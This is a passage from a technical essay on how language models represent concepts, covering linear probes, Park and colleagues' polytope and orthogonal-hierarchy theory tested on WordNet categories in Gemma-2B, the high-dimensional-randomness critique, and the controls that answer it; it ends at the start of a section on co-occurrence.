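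The puzzle's solver instead tested whether "country" matched an "and", "or" or exclusive-or of any two of the other seven features. The best of the 63 combinations agreed with it 51.2% of the time, which is chance, so "country" is not redundant. But the same check would have missed the answer in Othello, where nobody had labelled ownership. Probing for "exactly one of food and country" would be a closer parallel. Along the food axis, that label runs no, yes, no, yes, like the second bit of the stack, so a single threshold on that axis would not recover it. A linear probe might still find it in another direction, and the same goes for combinations with the other six features.

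Probe capacity is a separate problem, because a flexible probe can compute a feature that the network never computed. The moves in an Othello game determine the board, so a flexible enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board from the moves. Lee and colleagues recall that Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences in 2019 because they wanted to prevent the probe from learning to parse.

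Li, Hopkins and colleagues controlled for probe capacity by training the same probes on a model with random weights. The nonlinear probes got at least 25% of squares wrong, barely better than the linear ones, so they were not computing the board from the moves. However, this control can't detect a probe that computes only the last step. On the trained model, the probe only had to combine the ownership information the model supplied with whose turn it was. It couldn't do this on the random model, which doesn't supply ownership.

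A better safeguard is to replace the flexible probe with the simplest formula that performs as well. The puzzle's solver showed that the squared position on the food axis detects "country" almost as well as a probe with a hidden layer. The formula takes its direction from the "food" probe and has almost nothing left to fit, so it has little capacity to compute "country" if the network hasn't already done so.

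Finally, a probe can read a feature that has no effect on the output. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. They trained networks to identify the type of clothing in pictures tinted one of ten colours, and varied how closely colour correlated with type. A linear probe could read the colour from the activations even when it was random and therefore useless for the task.

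Walker and colleagues propose looking at what the network does to an input instead of where the input lies in activation space. In a small enough region of inputs, a network with rectified units is a linear map plus a constant. The centroid of a region summarises that map by recording how much the sum of all outputs changes when each input entry increases. For the two units that read the comfortable range, the centroid is −1 below 18 degrees, 0 from 18 to 24 and 1 above 24. They claim that features are directions among the centroids. In the clothing experiment, a linear probe on centroids could read colour only to the extent that colour was relevant to the task. In GPT-2 Large, a score based on centroids ranked a neuron already known to promote the word "an" at about the 99.8th percentile of its layer.

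Lee and colleagues list an earlier paper by the same group, which called the idea "centroid affinity", among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. The clothing experiment doesn't support that classification, because it shows only that activations contain linear directions the network doesn't need. A counterexample would have to show that a feature the network does need lacks a linear direction. Walker and colleagues even argue that a network with rectified units can treat two groups of inputs as distinct features only if a linear boundary separates them at some layer. Centroids also don't make threshold codes linear. In the temperature example, the comfortable range has the middle value, 0, so isolating it still takes two thresholds. The sum can also hide a real effect, because when a feature raises one output and lowers another by the same amount, the two changes cancel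 out.

An intervention tests more directly whether a network uses a code. In the puzzle network, the eight answers depend on the text only through the 64 activations, so the later layers must get "country" from them. The solver did not report an intervention to check whether they get it from the food axis. One could take a text that mentions both food and a country and move its activations further from zero on the food side of the axis. If the later layers use the code as described, the "country" answer should change to no while the "food" answer stays yes.

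## Categories as polytopes and hierarchies as orthogonal steps

In the puzzle network, texts about countries lay in the middle of an axis, so no single threshold could isolate them. The same problem arises for any property with three or more values. If a language model arranged "mammal", "bird" and "fish" along one line, one of the three would lie between the other two. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Park, Choe and colleagues propose that each category has its own vector and that related categories form the corners of a polytope, the shape enclosed by a finite set of points. Under the rule they derive for hierarchies, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a step at right angles to it.

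### One space for words and contexts

The theory covers only the last step of a language model, which turns an activation vector into probabilities for the next token. Let λ(x) be the activation vector at the end of the final layer for a text x. Each token y in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector γ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The log odds between two tokens are then

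log [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes these log odds by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text was.

A concept now has two candidate vectors. For the change from male to female, we could take the difference between the activation vectors for "She is the" and "He is the", or the difference between the unembedding vectors for "queen" and "king". The two need not point the same way, just as the vector that stores a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. The inner product from Park and colleagues' earlier paper, which unified the subspace, measurement and intervention versions of the hypothesis, amounts to a change of coordinates that brings the two vectors together:

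g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) for tokens, and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x) for texts.

The model's probabilities stay the same, because A and A⁻ᵀ cancel in the dot product and γ₀ shifts every token's score by the same amount. The right A also makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently in a text, as its language and the sex of its subject can. The dot product in these coordinates is called the "causal inner product".

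Park and colleagues estimate the transformation by whitening. They subtract the average unembedding vector and multiply by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, so that the vocabulary's vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same transformation and treats any remaining overlap between two concepts as a sign that they are not fully separable.

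### How a category vector gets its length

The concepts in the earlier paper had two opposite values, but "animal" has no opposite, and "kind of animal" has more than two values. The earlier theory also gave each concept a direction but no length. This makes it hard to combine concepts, because the direction of "bird minus mammal" depends on the lengths of the two vectors.

Park and colleagues solve both problems by requiring more of a concept vector. Adding the vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of a mammal and a bird. If it changed those odds, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". It must also leave the relative odds unchanged for every other choice among animals, and for every choice among things that are not animals.

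Suppose a vector of length 1 in the "animal" direction has a dot product of 3 with "dog" and "cat" and 0 with "car" and "flower". Adding it multiplies the odds of "dog" against "car" by e³, or about 20, and leaves the odds of "dog" against "cat" unchanged. If the dot product with "dog" were 3.5 instead, adding the vector would multiply the odds of "dog" against "cat" by about 1.65, which breaks the requirement that those odds stay the same.

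The general argument is the same. Adding the "animal" vector must not change the log odds between any two animal words y₀ and y₁, so both words have the same dot product with the vector. Any two non-animal words must also have the same dot product with it. Since adding the vector must make animal words more likely relative to other words, the dot product for animal words is higher by some amount b. If we choose the origin so that the dot product is 0 for all other words, it is b for all animal words.

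Park and colleagues use this b as the missing length, defining the vector for "animal" as the one that points in this direction and has length b. Its dot product is b² with an animal word and 0 with any other word. Dividing by the squared length gives 1 for animal words and 0 for all others, which is the form they test in their experiments.

The result describes what a perfect linear representation would look like if a model had one. It implies that a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog. Park and colleagues doubt that training produces anything so exact, and expect the values to scatter around b and 0 with a spread small compared with b.

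### Polytopes and simplices

A simplified vocabulary satisfies all of these conditions. Suppose that in the new coordinates every mammal word has the vector (3, 0, 0, 0), every bird word (0, 3, 0, 0), every fish word (0, 0, 3, 0) and every plant word (0, 0, 0, 3). Each category's vector can equal the vector of its words. The dot product of the "mammal" vector with any mammal word is 9, the vector's squared length, and with any other word it is 0.

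The vector for "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 0). It has a dot product of 3 with every mammal, bird and fish word, and 0 with every plant word. Its squared length is also 3, as the definition requires.

The polytope of a category is the convex hull of the vectors for its members, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For the three kinds of animal, it is a triangle with corners at (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0). The "animal" vector ends at the centre of this triangle and is perpendicular to it.

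The definition applies to any list of categories, even unrelated ones such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running", an example from Park and colleagues. To describe more natural lists, they add a condition under which the polytope is a simplex, so that k categories span k − 1 dimensions. The categories must exclude one another, and for every way of dividing probability among them, some activation vector must make the model produce that division.

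A line fails this condition for three categories. Suppose "small", "medium" and "large" sit at 0, 1 and 2 on one axis and start out equally likely. Moving the activation vector by α along the axis multiplies their probabilities by 1, e^α and e^2α before normalisation. A positive α raises "large" the most and a negative α raises "small" the most, so the probability of "medium" never exceeds one third. If the categories are instead at the corners of a triangle, moving the vector towards one corner, at right angles to the opposite side, raises that category's probability without changing the odds between the other two. The proof for larger k repeats this argument for each corner.

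The condition is a weaker test of naturalness than it sounds. Three vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions almost never fall on one line, so "dog", "sandwich" and "running" would probably meet the condition too. Critics later reported the same shapes for random words.

### Why the step from parent to child is perpendicular

The rule for hierarchies says that the vector for a parent category, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the step from it to a child, such as "mammal". In the example, the step is

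(3, 0, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 1, 0) = (2, −1, −1, 0),

and its dot product with (1, 1, 1, 0) is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

To see why this should hold in general, consider what the step does when we add it to an activation vector. Write b_m and b_a for the lengths of the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. The step's dot product with a word is

- b_m² − b_a² if the word is a mammal,
- −b_a² if it is another kind of animal,
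- 0 if it is not an animal.

Adding the step therefore raises the odds of mammals relative to other animals without changing the odds within each of these three groups. The step represents the contrast "a mammal rather than another animal".

In the shared coordinates, the direction that steers a contrast is also the direction in which words on its two sides differ. In the example, a mammal word minus the average of a bird word and a fish word is (3, −1.5, −1.5, 0), which is 1.5 times the step. Words for mammals and other animals have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, since they all name animals. The difference between them is therefore orthogonal to that vector, and so is the step.

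The argument depends on the choice of coordinates, the problem Yao and colleagues raised about findings of orthogonality in general. Park and colleagues confirmed this in Gemma-2B, a small Google language model. When they centred the unembedding vectors but did not whiten them, parents were no longer perpendicular to the steps.

Other right angles follow from this one. The vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", because "bird" and "mammal" have the same dot product with "animal". Successive steps down the hierarchy are also perpendicular, such as the step from "organism" to "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal". The vector for "dog" is therefore a sum of perpendicular vectors: "organism", the step from "organism" to "animal", the step from "animal" to "mammal", and the step from "mammal" to "dog".

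If the theory is right, the directions for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily and may be hard for sparse autoencoders to disentangle. Park and colleagues suggest looking instead for "animal" and the steps from it to "mammal" and "bird", which would be cleanly separated and just as easy to interpret.

### Tests on WordNet categories

To test the theory on many categories, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Each category includes the words of all its subcategories, so "dog" counts as both a mammal and an animal. The researchers added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept categories with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

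A good estimate of a category's vector should give all its words about the same high value. The estimator is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups. Let μ be the mean of the category's whitened word vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. The direction u and the vector v are

u = Σ⁺μ / ‖Σ⁺μ‖, v = (u·μ)u,

where Σ⁺ is a generalised inverse of Σ. As Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain, this u makes the words' average projection as large as possible relative to their spread. If the words vary equally in all directions, v is simply their mean. A category with 50 words is far too small to determine a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so Park and colleagues stabilised the estimate with a method called shrinkage. They also tried the plain mean, but the projections onto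 it varied more.

For each category, the researchers fitted the vector to 70% of the words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. Dividing each projection by the vector's squared length makes the training words average exactly 1 by construction, so only the held-out words test the theory. Their projections were near 1 for most categories, while those of random words were near 0. As a control, the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors so that each word received another word's vector. The held-out projections then fell to about 0. The results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

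This is good evidence that words in a category share a component that carries over to held-out words. It is a less demanding test of the claim that all other words score 0. Random words rarely come from a neighbouring category, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether bird words score 0 on the "mammal" vector. The split can also place "dog" in the training words and "dogs" in the held-out words, which makes it easier to generalize.

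The vectors for neighbouring categories suggest that these scores are not exactly 0. Park and colleagues found that categories close together in WordNet, such as "mammal" and "bird", had similar vectors, and that the similarity between siblings disappeared after shuffling. They attribute this similarity to the "animal" component that both vectors contain, but a shared component does not guarantee similarity. In the simplified vocabulary, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain (1, 1, 1, 0) but are perpendicular, because the steps from "animal" to each point partly in opposite directions. Since the estimated vectors are close to the average of a category's words, similar vectors for "mammal" and "bird" probably mean that bird words score above 0 on "mammal".

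### Steering between categories

Park and colleagues then tested whether moving between two parent categories changes the choice between two child categories. They took the difference between two parent vectors, scaled it to length 1, and added it to the network's final activation vector. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log odds over all word pairs.

| Vector added | Effect on that contrast | Contrast between children | Effect on the children |
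|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170 on average. The odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly change on average, as the theory predicts.

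The requirement holds only loosely for individual words. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular reptile and a particular mammal often change by a factor of three or more, in either direction. After whitening, two random vocabulary words would differ by about 1.4 along any unit vector, and the spread among mammals and reptiles is not much smaller. The theory is right that the gap between plants and animals is several times larger than this spread.

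The table is also less independent of the earlier tests than an intervention usually is. At the last layer, the change in log odds equals the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two words' vectors, so it can be calculated without running the model on any text. Park and colleagues fitted the added vectors to all the words in each category, holding none out, and the estimator favours directions along which a category's words vary little, so some of the agreement is built into the method.

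### Testing the right angles

For every category in the hierarchy, Park and colleagues also measured the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child. It was close to 0, so the two were nearly perpendicular. But even unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this result needed controls.

One control replaced the parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. Lee and colleagues point out that this is almost guaranteed. If the child's vector c is perpendicular to an unrelated vector r, the dot product of r with the step c − r is −‖r‖², which is negative whenever r is nonzero. If c and r have equal length, the cosine is −0.71. The control therefore shows only that the random category's vector is nonzero.

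Shuffling the unembedding vectors is more informative. At first the shuffled vectors also gave right angles, although they carry no meaning, because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Shuffled word vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and if the parent's vector is their average, it is also perpendicular to the step from there to the average of any subset. The simplified vocabulary has the same property, because its "animal" vector is the average of three perpendicular vectors of equal length.

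To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that the parent's sample no longer contained the child's. The cosine fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 for the real ones. The result was the same for successive steps down the hierarchy, for verbs, and in LLaMA-3-8B. This is the best evidence that the right angles depend on how the model represents words and not just on the estimation procedure, although Nava and Wyart later obtained roughly the same pattern from word co-occurrence alone.

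### Reading three categories from a triangle

To see how a polytope affects linear probes, we can place three categories at the corners of a triangle in two dimensions, with "mammal" at (2, −1), "bird" at (−1, 2) and "fish" at (−1, −1). The table shows four weighted sums of the coordinates x and y.

| Weighted sum | Mammal | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| y | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| −x − y | −1 | −1 | 2 |
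| x − y | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Each of the first three sums identifies one category with a single threshold at 0, so three linear probes, or one softmax over the three sums, recover the kind of animal perfectly.

No single axis allows each of the three categories to be isolated with one cut. Along x − y, one cut isolates "mammal" and another isolates "bird", but "fish" lies between them and needs two cuts. Along x, "bird" and "fish" coincide. Every other axis has one of these problems, because among three points on a line, either two coincide or one lies between the others. A probe trained to predict the categories as the numbers 1, 2 and 3 would still perform well here, since some weighted sum fits any three numbers at the corners of a triangle. But that sum would again put one category in the middle.

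Interventions also work if we know the starting category. Adding (−3, 3) turns a mammal into a bird, and adding (0, 3) turns a fish into a bird. Moving far enough towards "bird" would make it the most likely category from any starting point, because its sum would eventually exceed the other two. However, no single direction means "kind of animal" in the way that one direction can mean "more positive sentiment".

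A simplex also helps linear readout because one cut can separate any group of corners from the rest. To detect "mammal or bird" in the triangle, we check whether x + y is above 0. Polytopes with more corners than a simplex can lose this property. If four categories sit at the corners of a square, one cut can isolate any single corner, but no cut separates two opposite corners from the other two. The linear probes for disc colour in Othello failed because of this same exclusive-or pattern. Similarly, on the circle for days of the week, a linear probe can pick out Monday but not the pair "Monday or Thursday".

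If a fourth category lay inside the triangle, no single cut could isolate it either. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a description that could cover such cases, in which a category is the region where several attributes are all above their thresholds. A bird, for example, is whatever has feathers, lays eggs and can fly. Each attribute is linear, but isolating the category takes several cuts at once. Xiong argues that the polytope theory makes it hard to describe how two categories overlap or combine, because it defines categories only by the words they contain. Experiments on five WordNet domains, with attributes that GPT-4o assigned to each word, support Xiong's description.

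### Extension or counterexample

Park and colleagues present their theory as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis. It starts from yes-or-no features, such as "is a bird", each with its own vector, and derives everything else by adding and subtracting these vectors. Lee and colleagues accordingly list the paper as both theoretical and empirical support for the hypothesis.

The polytope representation is a counterexample only to the narrower claim that each concept has one direction, and only if the concept is "kind of animal" rather than "bird". In slides for a 2024 workshop, Park and colleagues described the challenge as "a linear direction can only encode a binary concept". A concept with k values at the corners of a simplex needs k − 1 dimensions, so a method that assumes one dimension per concept would miss most of it.

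Polytope representations meet the conditions that the onion representation fails. Different categories have different directions, and their vectors combine by addition. Adding more of the "bird" vector makes birds more likely and never turns "bird" into "fish", whereas rescaling a token's vector in an onion changes the sequence position it encodes. A separate linear probe can also read out each category. Under Olah's definition, a polytope is therefore a linear feature with several dimensions.

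The boundary for what counts as a counterexample is inconsistent. Lee and colleagues count the circle for days of the week as one, although, like a polytope, it needs more than one dimension and a separate probe could detect each day. One difference is that the days have an order, which the circle captures but seven separate features would not. Describing an unordered category, such as kinds of animal, as several yes-or-no features loses less information.

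### Categories in earlier layers

The theory covers only the last layer and single-token words. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, removed both limits. They studied middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For example, Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia.

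They first fitted a linear map from the activation vector of a child, such as "Osaka", to that of its parent. Running the map backwards gave a vector for each parent category. To classify a new name, they chose the category whose vector had the largest dot product with the name's activation vector, the same readout as in the triangle. They tested on branches of the hierarchy left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

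In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations. The researchers then tried to change the model's answer, for example from France to Germany for "Paris is part of", by subtracting one category vector and adding the other. This succeeded in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. The data included only facts that the model had identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the failures are unlikely to come from missing knowledge.

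These results show that one linear readout per category often works in middle layers, and that the model often uses the same vectors. They don't show that the categories form the polytopes or right angles that the theory predicts. Sakata and colleagues could not compare their results with the earlier estimator in those layers, because it requires unembedding vectors.

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether a many-valued concept needs more than one direction. They compared ten methods for locating concepts such as animals, countries and years in four language models. To test a method, they drew random points from the region the method identified and moved the model's activation vector towards each one. A good region for animals, for example, should make the model write only about animals, and about many different ones.

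Flat regions with several dimensions and their own centre did better than both single directions and flat regions centred on zero. Much of the advantage came from the centre, which was the concept's average activation vector, rather than from the choice of directions around it. In polytope terms, the part shared by all animals seems to have mattered more than the steps that distinguish them. The test may also disadvantage single directions because its points are spread evenly around the centre. If the centre is zero, half of them push the model away from the concept. No method consistently did better than prompting the model to write about the concept.

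## Whether random words form the same polytopes

The right angles and polytopes in Gemma-2B might have little to do with meaning. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025 blog track), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that almost any set of words produces both patterns in a space with thousands of dimensions. They ran Park and colleagues' code on words that form no hierarchy and got much the same pictures. The critique first appeared in 2024, and Park and colleagues responded by adding several controls to their paper.

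### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained model

Park and colleagues illustrated their theory with plots of animal words. Some plots show the plane that contains two concept vectors, such as those for "animal" and "mammal", and others show the three-dimensional space that contains the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish". Golechha and colleagues made the same kinds of plots for two word lists written by ChatGPT. One list sorted emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness, and the other had five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated objects.

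Both lists gave right angles much like those for animals. The nonsense categories also formed a simplex, with each category's words gathered around its own corner. Golechha and colleagues then repeated the test on the animal words with Gemma's unembedding matrix replaced by random numbers, as in a model before training, and the right angles and polytopes still appeared. The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls both results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

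ChatGPT's nonsense words might have had something in common, so a reader of the first version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

### Right angles in 2,048 dimensions

Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 entries. The cosine between two independent random directions in d dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.022 for d = 2,048. A typical pair of random directions is therefore within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle.

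Whitening guarantees something similar for any vocabulary. After whitening, the average squared length of a word's vector is d, and the average squared dot product of two words drawn at random is also d. The typical cosine is therefore about √d/d = 1/√d whatever the vectors were before whitening, so it cannot distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

But the average covers all pairs of Gemma's 256,000 tokens. If 500 of those tokens are animal words, only about four pairs in a million consist of two animal words. Animal words could therefore have cosines of 0.1 or much more with one another without noticeably changing the average.

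The fact that random vectors are nearly perpendicular also explains only some of the right angles. If the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "mammal" were unrelated, "animal" would be nearly perpendicular to the difference between the other two, as the theory predicts. But the rule for parents and children would fail, as it did with random parents. When random words do satisfy this rule, they do so because the child's words are also among the parent's.

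### A made-up hierarchy of six tokens

Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". These categories have no connection to how anyone uses the tokens.

Let each category's vector be the average of its tokens:

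blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The vector from "blegg" to "lant" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The made-up hierarchy therefore satisfies the rule exactly.

Golechha and colleagues instead write "blegg" as the sum (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The dot product is then 1 − 3 = −2, so their example as written breaks the rule it is meant to satisfy. Using the average fixes this and is also what Park and colleagues' definition requires. Under that definition, the dot product of a category's vector with each member must equal the category vector's squared length, and for the average both are 1/3.

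The result holds for any parent with n tokens and any child made of m of those tokens. Each of the m shared tokens adds 1/(nm) to the dot product of the two averages, for a total of 1/n. The parent's squared length is also 1/n. The dot product of the parent with the step is the difference between these two values, so it is always 0. Centring the token vectors leaves them not quite perpendicular, because they must then sum to zero, but the result still holds as long as all tokens have the same length and all pairs have the same dot product.

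Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular and the cancellation is only approximate. In an appendix to the revised paper, Park and colleagues derive the same result for random vectors, whose averages satisfy the rule with high probability when the parent includes the child's words.

### What a picture of a simplex can show

A simplex is even easier to get, because a few random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on one line or in one plane.

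Golechha and colleagues add that a random point almost never falls inside the convex hull of a few others. The hull of fewer than 2,048 points is flat in at least one direction, so it has no volume, and a random point has zero probability of landing in it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) reviews results for larger numbers of points, including a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points drawn uniformly from a ball. Golechha and colleagues calculate that a new category would be likely to land inside the hull only once there were on the order of 2¹⁰²⁴/2,048 categories, or about 10³⁰⁵.

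If each category's vector lies outside the convex hull of the others, a linear probe could separate it from them with a single threshold, even if the categories were meaningless. In 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can also fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 2,049 words, barring coincidences such as three words on one line. For a set that small, the probe's accuracy on its training words is not evidence of a category.

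But the pictures also show each category's words clustering around its corner, which looks like a real finding. Park points to this clustering as the theory's actual prediction and acknowledges that the words are slightly dispersed in practice.

Sets of unrelated words also cluster, because the plots show the same words that were used to estimate the corners. In whitened coordinates, words have a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction. The average of 100 unrelated words has a length of about √(2,048/100) ≈ 4.5. When those words are projected onto the direction of their average, their mean projection equals that length, while the mean for other words is about 0. The set is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary. Another 100 unrelated words added to the same category would land near 0.

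Park and colleagues also used every word both to estimate the vectors and to draw the polytope plots, so the shape of a plot alone can't show whether its words are animals or a random set.

The size of the simplex is more informative. If animal words have an average cosine of 0.1 with one another, the average of 100 of them has a length of about 15, compared with 4.5 for 100 unrelated words. This would explain why the reader who drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary got smaller simplices than those for animals.

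### Joy and sadness

Golechha and colleagues raise a different objection using emotion words. They expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions because the emotions are opposites. In their plot, the vectors seemed to be at a right angle, and they concluded that whitening destroys a relationship the representation should contain.

Park replied in October 2024 that the plot could not show this. Its two axes came from the vectors for "sadness" and for emotions in general, and nobody had estimated a vector for "joy". Using the critics' own word lists, Park estimated both vectors and found a cosine of 0.22 between "sadness" and "joy". The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so those two vectors are not perpendicular, contrary to the plot's caption.

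The second number, 0.68, is a weaker rebuttal than it seems. It is about what we'd expect if joy and sadness were close to perpendicular, since two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.71. The cosine of 0.22 is ten times the typical value for unrelated vectors, and it is positive, probably because all emotion words share a component. The critics were right that the two vectors aren't opposed, but wrong to treat their plot as evidence that joy and sadness are related in the same way as random words.

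Whether the vectors for joy and sadness should point in opposite directions depends on what they represent. According to the critics' account of an email exchange, Park and colleagues argued that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. "Her strongest emotion was" would be one. In the theory, the vector for "sadness" contrasts sad words with all other words, including "table". The contrast between joy and sadness is instead the difference between their two vectors. Adding that difference steers a model from one emotion to the other, whatever the angle between the vectors.

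Golechha and colleagues remained concerned about steering, and their concern is reasonable for the common method of subtracting one emotion's vector to produce its opposite. The "sadness" and "joy" vectors have a cosine of 0.22, so subtracting "sadness" would make joyful words slightly less likely relative to words unrelated to emotion.

### What each new control isolates

Park also agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The revised paper therefore added the random-parent and shuffled-vector controls already described. Shuffling the word vectors is equivalent to inventing concepts that keep only the set relations. In Park's example, the child concept might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent concept the same words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

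| Measurement | Shuffled vectors | Real vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of parent and step, all words used | About 0 | About 0 |
| Cosine of parent and step, separate samples | About −0.2 | About 0 |
| Score of held-out words on their category's vector | About 0 | Near 1 |

The first row shows that the six-token argument also holds at the scale of a real vocabulary, so finding right angles when using all the words is not evidence for the theory.

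The random-parent control is weak evidence because, as Lee and colleagues object, its result is almost guaranteed, so an untrained model would pass it too. It does rule out one simple explanation, that parents and steps are perpendicular only because all vectors are perpendicular to each other.

Sampling the parent and child separately is a better control, and we can calculate what it should give for shuffled vectors. Suppose a parent has 200 words and its child has 100 of them. Drawing 70% of each separately gives 140 and 70 words, with 49 words in both samples on average. If all words are equally long and perpendicular, the dot product of the two averages is 49/(70 × 140) = 1/200 of a word's squared length. The squared length of the parent's average is 1/140 of a word's squared length, so the two no longer cancel, and the cosine is −0.24. For a parent three times as large as the child,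 it is −0.19. Unrelated words should therefore produce roughly the reported value of about −0.2.

The result for real vectors stays close to 0 because the words in a category share a component that every sample contains. If the average pairwise cosine among the 200 parent words is 0.1, the same calculation gives −0.06 instead of −0.24.

But all this calculation assumes about the child is that its words come from the parent, so a random half of all animal words would pass the test just as well as the mammal words do. The separate samples show that "animal" is more than an arbitrary list of words, but not that "mammal" is a natural subdivision of it, which a hierarchy requires.

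Part of the agreement also follows from averaging alone. If every animal word belongs to exactly one kind, the "animal" average is the average of the kinds' averages, weighted by their sizes. The steps from "animal" to its kinds, weighted the same way, therefore sum to zero, and so do their dot products with "animal", whatever the vectors are. Individual steps can still be far from perpendicular to "animal". If two equally large kinds have the averages (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), the "animal" average is (1, 0), and the steps' cosines with it are 0.45 and −0.45.

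The theory predicts that each cosine is close to 0, because no kind of animal is more of an animal than another. Park and colleagues plot every category separately, and the values for real vectors stay near 0. Their estimator is only roughly an average, so the cancellation is not exact in their data.

The steering experiment has no shuffled control. The vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds by 5.1 on the same words that Park and colleagues used to fit it. Under the same procedure, two lists of 150 unrelated words each would give an increase of about √(2 × 2,048/150) ≈ 5.2. With longer lists, chance would explain less of the effect. Fitting the vector on some words and measuring the change on others would show whether the effect is more than chance.

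### Tests that random words fail

Held-out words separate meaning from geometry most clearly. If N words with an average cosine of ρ determine a category's vector, and the vector is their plain average, new words from the category should have an average score of

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Unrelated words have ρ = 0 and score 0 in any number of dimensions. With N = 100, a ρ of 0.1 gives a score of 0.92. The real categories score near 1, but about 0 after shuffling, which is good evidence that words in a category have something in common in Gemma's representation. The claim that the results are trivial in high dimensions is fair for the pictures but too strong for these scores.

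Words can score high on this test while sharing little, since a ρ of only 0.05 gives a score of 0.84. The exact theory requires all animal words to have nearly the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and a high score does not show that they do. A fairer split would also keep all forms of a word, such as "dog" and "dogs", on the same side.

The critics acknowledged in a comment on their first post that the new shuffling controls were much better. But in their later ICLR poster, they repeated the claim that random data give similar results and did not address the held-out scores.

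One could test the polytopes themselves by estimating the corners from some of the words and plotting only the others. The held-out mammals, birds and fish should gather near three different corners, while the nonsense words should fall around the origin. The revised paper's scores suggest that the animal words would move away from the origin, but they don't show how well the corners would separate.

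To test the hierarchy, real kinds of animals should be compared with random groups of animals. For both, the step from the "animal" vector to the group's vector should be perpendicular to the "animal" vector. Only for real kinds should held-out members score higher than other animals along that step. This result would show that the vectors reflect how people use the words, but not that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, since Nava and Wyart derive a similar arrangement from word co-occurrence.

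## Deriving hierarchical geometry from word co-occurrence

The right angles that Park and colleagues found in Gemma-2B also appear, approximately, in vectors built from a simple rule for how often words occur together. Nava and Wyart derive them in two steps: word vectors follow from co-occurrence, and words close together in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more often than distant ones.

### From counts to word vectors

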